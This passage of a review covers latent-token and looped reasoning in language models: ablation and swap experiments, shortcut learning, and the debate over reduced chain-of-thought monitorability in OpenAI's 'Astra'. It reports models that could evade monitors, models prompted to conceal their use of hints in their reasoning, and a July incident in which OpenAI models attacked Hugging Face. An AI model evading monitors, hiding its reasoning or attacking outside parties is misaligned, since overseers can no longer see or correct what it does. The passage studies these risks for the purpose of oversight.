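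Even so, the later updates may still be useful. Many tokens are easy to predict because the model can read the part of the solution it has already written, but changing a few tokens can ruin a solution. If one update agreed with the full run on 99% of tokens, and the disagreements were independent, a 100-token solution would match on every token only about 37% of the time.

### Disturbing and replacing the states

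*The Weight of Silence* replaced a chess model's latent tokens with other vectors. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, first learned to explain its moves in five written sections. Further training replaced two of those sections with four latent tokens. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves, and the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. The table shows the percentage of legal moves with different vectors in the four latent positions, first on 100 boards and then on 1,000.

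| Content of the latent positions | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| None (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

(The trained model scored 58% here instead of 61% because repeated runs vary slightly.)

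Substituting the average vector or random vectors had no statistically detectable effect, even on 1,000 boards. The collapse with zeros shows that the model fails on an input that never occurred in training. It doesn't show that the model needed the content, because random vectors also destroy the content and had no detectable effect.

The latent tokens were also almost the same for every board. Their average cosine similarity was 0.992, so two vectors of equal length differ by about 13% of that length. That difference could still encode a chess position, but the replacement test shows that the model can make legal moves without it. The gain from reinforcement learning must therefore lie mostly in the weights. A version that reasoned in words gained about as much from the same reward, rising from 38% to 52%.

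The result is limited because each model comes from a single training run. Replacing a third written section had also cut the share of legal moves to 19%, so the latent training hadn't progressed far. The share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice stayed at 9% to 10%, so the study doesn't show whether latent tokens would matter in a model that had learned to play well.

Other models do seem to depend on their latent states. *The Weight of Silence* discusses Switch, a model trained on mathematics. Switch's score fell 9.5 points when random vectors of the same length replaced its latent states, and 19 points when it skipped the latent step. That test used only problems the model had already solved with a latent step, so its score could not rise. The paper also cites Chang and colleagues, who found that the earliest latent tokens carried information that helped determine the answer.

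A second example from the same discussion shows why matched controls matter. One team found that CODI's latent tokens alternated between storing and computing. Aswal and colleagues then found the same alternation in control models that lacked CODI's recurrence or its training method.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, used a more targeted disturbance. They trained four models of seven or eight billion weights with Coconut, using five latent tokens. They then used a linear classifier to find the direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from safe ones, and pushed either the written reasoning or the latent tokens along it. With Llama 3 8B, pushing the written steps changed the response as intended in 50% of cases, and pushing the latent tokens did so in 5%. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58% and 0%. But the gap was small with Qwen 2.5 7B,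 at 12% and 10%.

A model can depend on an update even if a small change to its hidden states during that update barely affects its answers. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction from Ouro's states during the second update, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. When they removed ten directions that together described much more of the state, only six did. Removing ten random directions had little effect. Later updates had apparently repaired the smaller change, so the first test alone would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't use its second update.

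Adding noise at the start of a loop is an even less informative test for a model with input injection. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise with 50 times the starting state's norm to Huginn, Parcae and the looped OLMo 2, and the models' answers hardly got worse. These models normally start from noise anyway. Ouro has no input injection and receives the question only in its starting state, and noise with four times that state's norm made its output broken or unrelated text.

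### Swapping states between problems

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning from a different question. The table shows accuracy on MMLU exam questions, as percentages.

| Model | Written steps | After swap | Latent tokens | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
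| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping latent tokens changed 8% to 23% of the answers, compared with 53% to 75% for swapping written steps. Swapping the latent tokens had little effect on accuracy, so they influenced some answers without making them more likely to be correct.

This is strong evidence that the latent tokens contributed little on MMLU, but the models had learned to use them on ProntoQA's logic puzzles. Many MMLU questions mainly require recall, which a model can do without intermediate steps. Swapping latent tokens between ProntoQA problems would have tested whether they carry reasoning on the task where the models learned to use them.

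Wang and Reid used prompts that require an intermediate concept, such as a country. They replaced only the part of the state that represents that concept with the part for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, this worked in 38% of 192 trials when they maintained the change through the second, third and fourth updates. The success rate was 42% in an ordinary model with 27 billion weights. Changing Ouro's state at a single update worked in only 21% to 29% of trials. After a change at the second update, later updates tended to restore the original answer, and by the fourth update that answer was already hard to change.

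This experiment gives the most direct evidence here that a looped model's intermediate states carry reasoning steps, because some swaps changed the answers in the predicted way. But most swaps failed, even when the researchers kept them in place.

Huginn's results were mixed. Swapping a concept it was about to name put the new concept among its five most likely words in 98% of trials. Swapping the intermediate concept in a two-step question changed the answer in only five of 90 trials. But Huginn answered only 28% of those questions correctly without a swap, so its weakness at the task may explain much of this failure.

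In another experiment, the researchers left Huginn's state alone and replaced the injected question partway through the run with one that differed by one word. The answer switched to that of the new question in all 30 runs, even when the model received the new question for only the last four of 16 updates. Huginn therefore probably doesn't use a 16-step chain on questions this simple. It seems to recompute its intermediate results from the injected question instead of storing them. When the researchers removed the injection halfway through, the answer became unreadable within about two updates.

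### Data where shortcuts fail

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on exam questions for which C was the right answer about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training.

A second experiment used HotpotQA questions and added a passage full of hints about the answer. A model trained without these passages scored about 60% whether the hints in the test were right, wrong or absent. A model trained with them scored nearly 100% when the hints were right, 13% when there were none and almost zero when they were wrong. Testing this second model only on data like its training set would not have revealed that it relied on the hints.

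The experiment doesn't show that latent tokens caused the problem. Errors that followed the hints rose from 20% after the first pass through the training data, which used only written steps, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent tokens. But by then the model had also seen twice as much biased data. A model trained for just as long with written steps might have learned the same shortcut, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Its authors call their explanation largely speculative.

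### Astra and readable reasoning

Only the developers of a commercial model can run most of these tests on it, because its hidden states aren't public. Developers still rely heavily on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and repeated hidden-state updates could leave them less of it to read.

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* caused alarm at the start of September 2026 because it reported that looping, which improved Astra's performance, would make less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim describes the source as an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

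Kahn (2026) collected the objections in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

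Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning and that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He still expected monitoring to become harder, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Other OpenAI researchers said that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms that Astra has a loop.

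Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published them by early December. In October, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) still described the looped design as speculation. The number of loops and the layers they cover therefore remain unknown.

OpenAI's model card for Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. According to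 Gizmodo, the company has said it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but didn't define that limit.

The cause of the decrease is in dispute. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributes it to greater capability rather than to the architecture. This is plausible, since a better model may need fewer written steps even at the same depth. But a loop could also contribute. Only OpenAI could separate the two effects, by comparing Astra with an unlooped model trained the same way.

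Public models offer only a rough guide to how looping affects the readability of reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang gave Ouro's Thinking models hints and measured how often the written reasoning admitted using them. When the prompt told the models to conceal the hints, running more than the four updates used in training made the reasoning less revealing on some tasks but not on others. The models still solved most kinds of task about as well with the extra updates. Looped models weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Looping can therefore make reasoning less readable, but it doesn't always, at least in small models.

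Decoding hidden states can't yet replace readable text. Ouro's states are fairly easy to decode at the end of each update because its training loss covered all of them, and other developers could train their loops the same way. But Wang and Reid warn that their method detects only content that is affecting the next word, so it would miss a plan that the model wasn't yet acting on.
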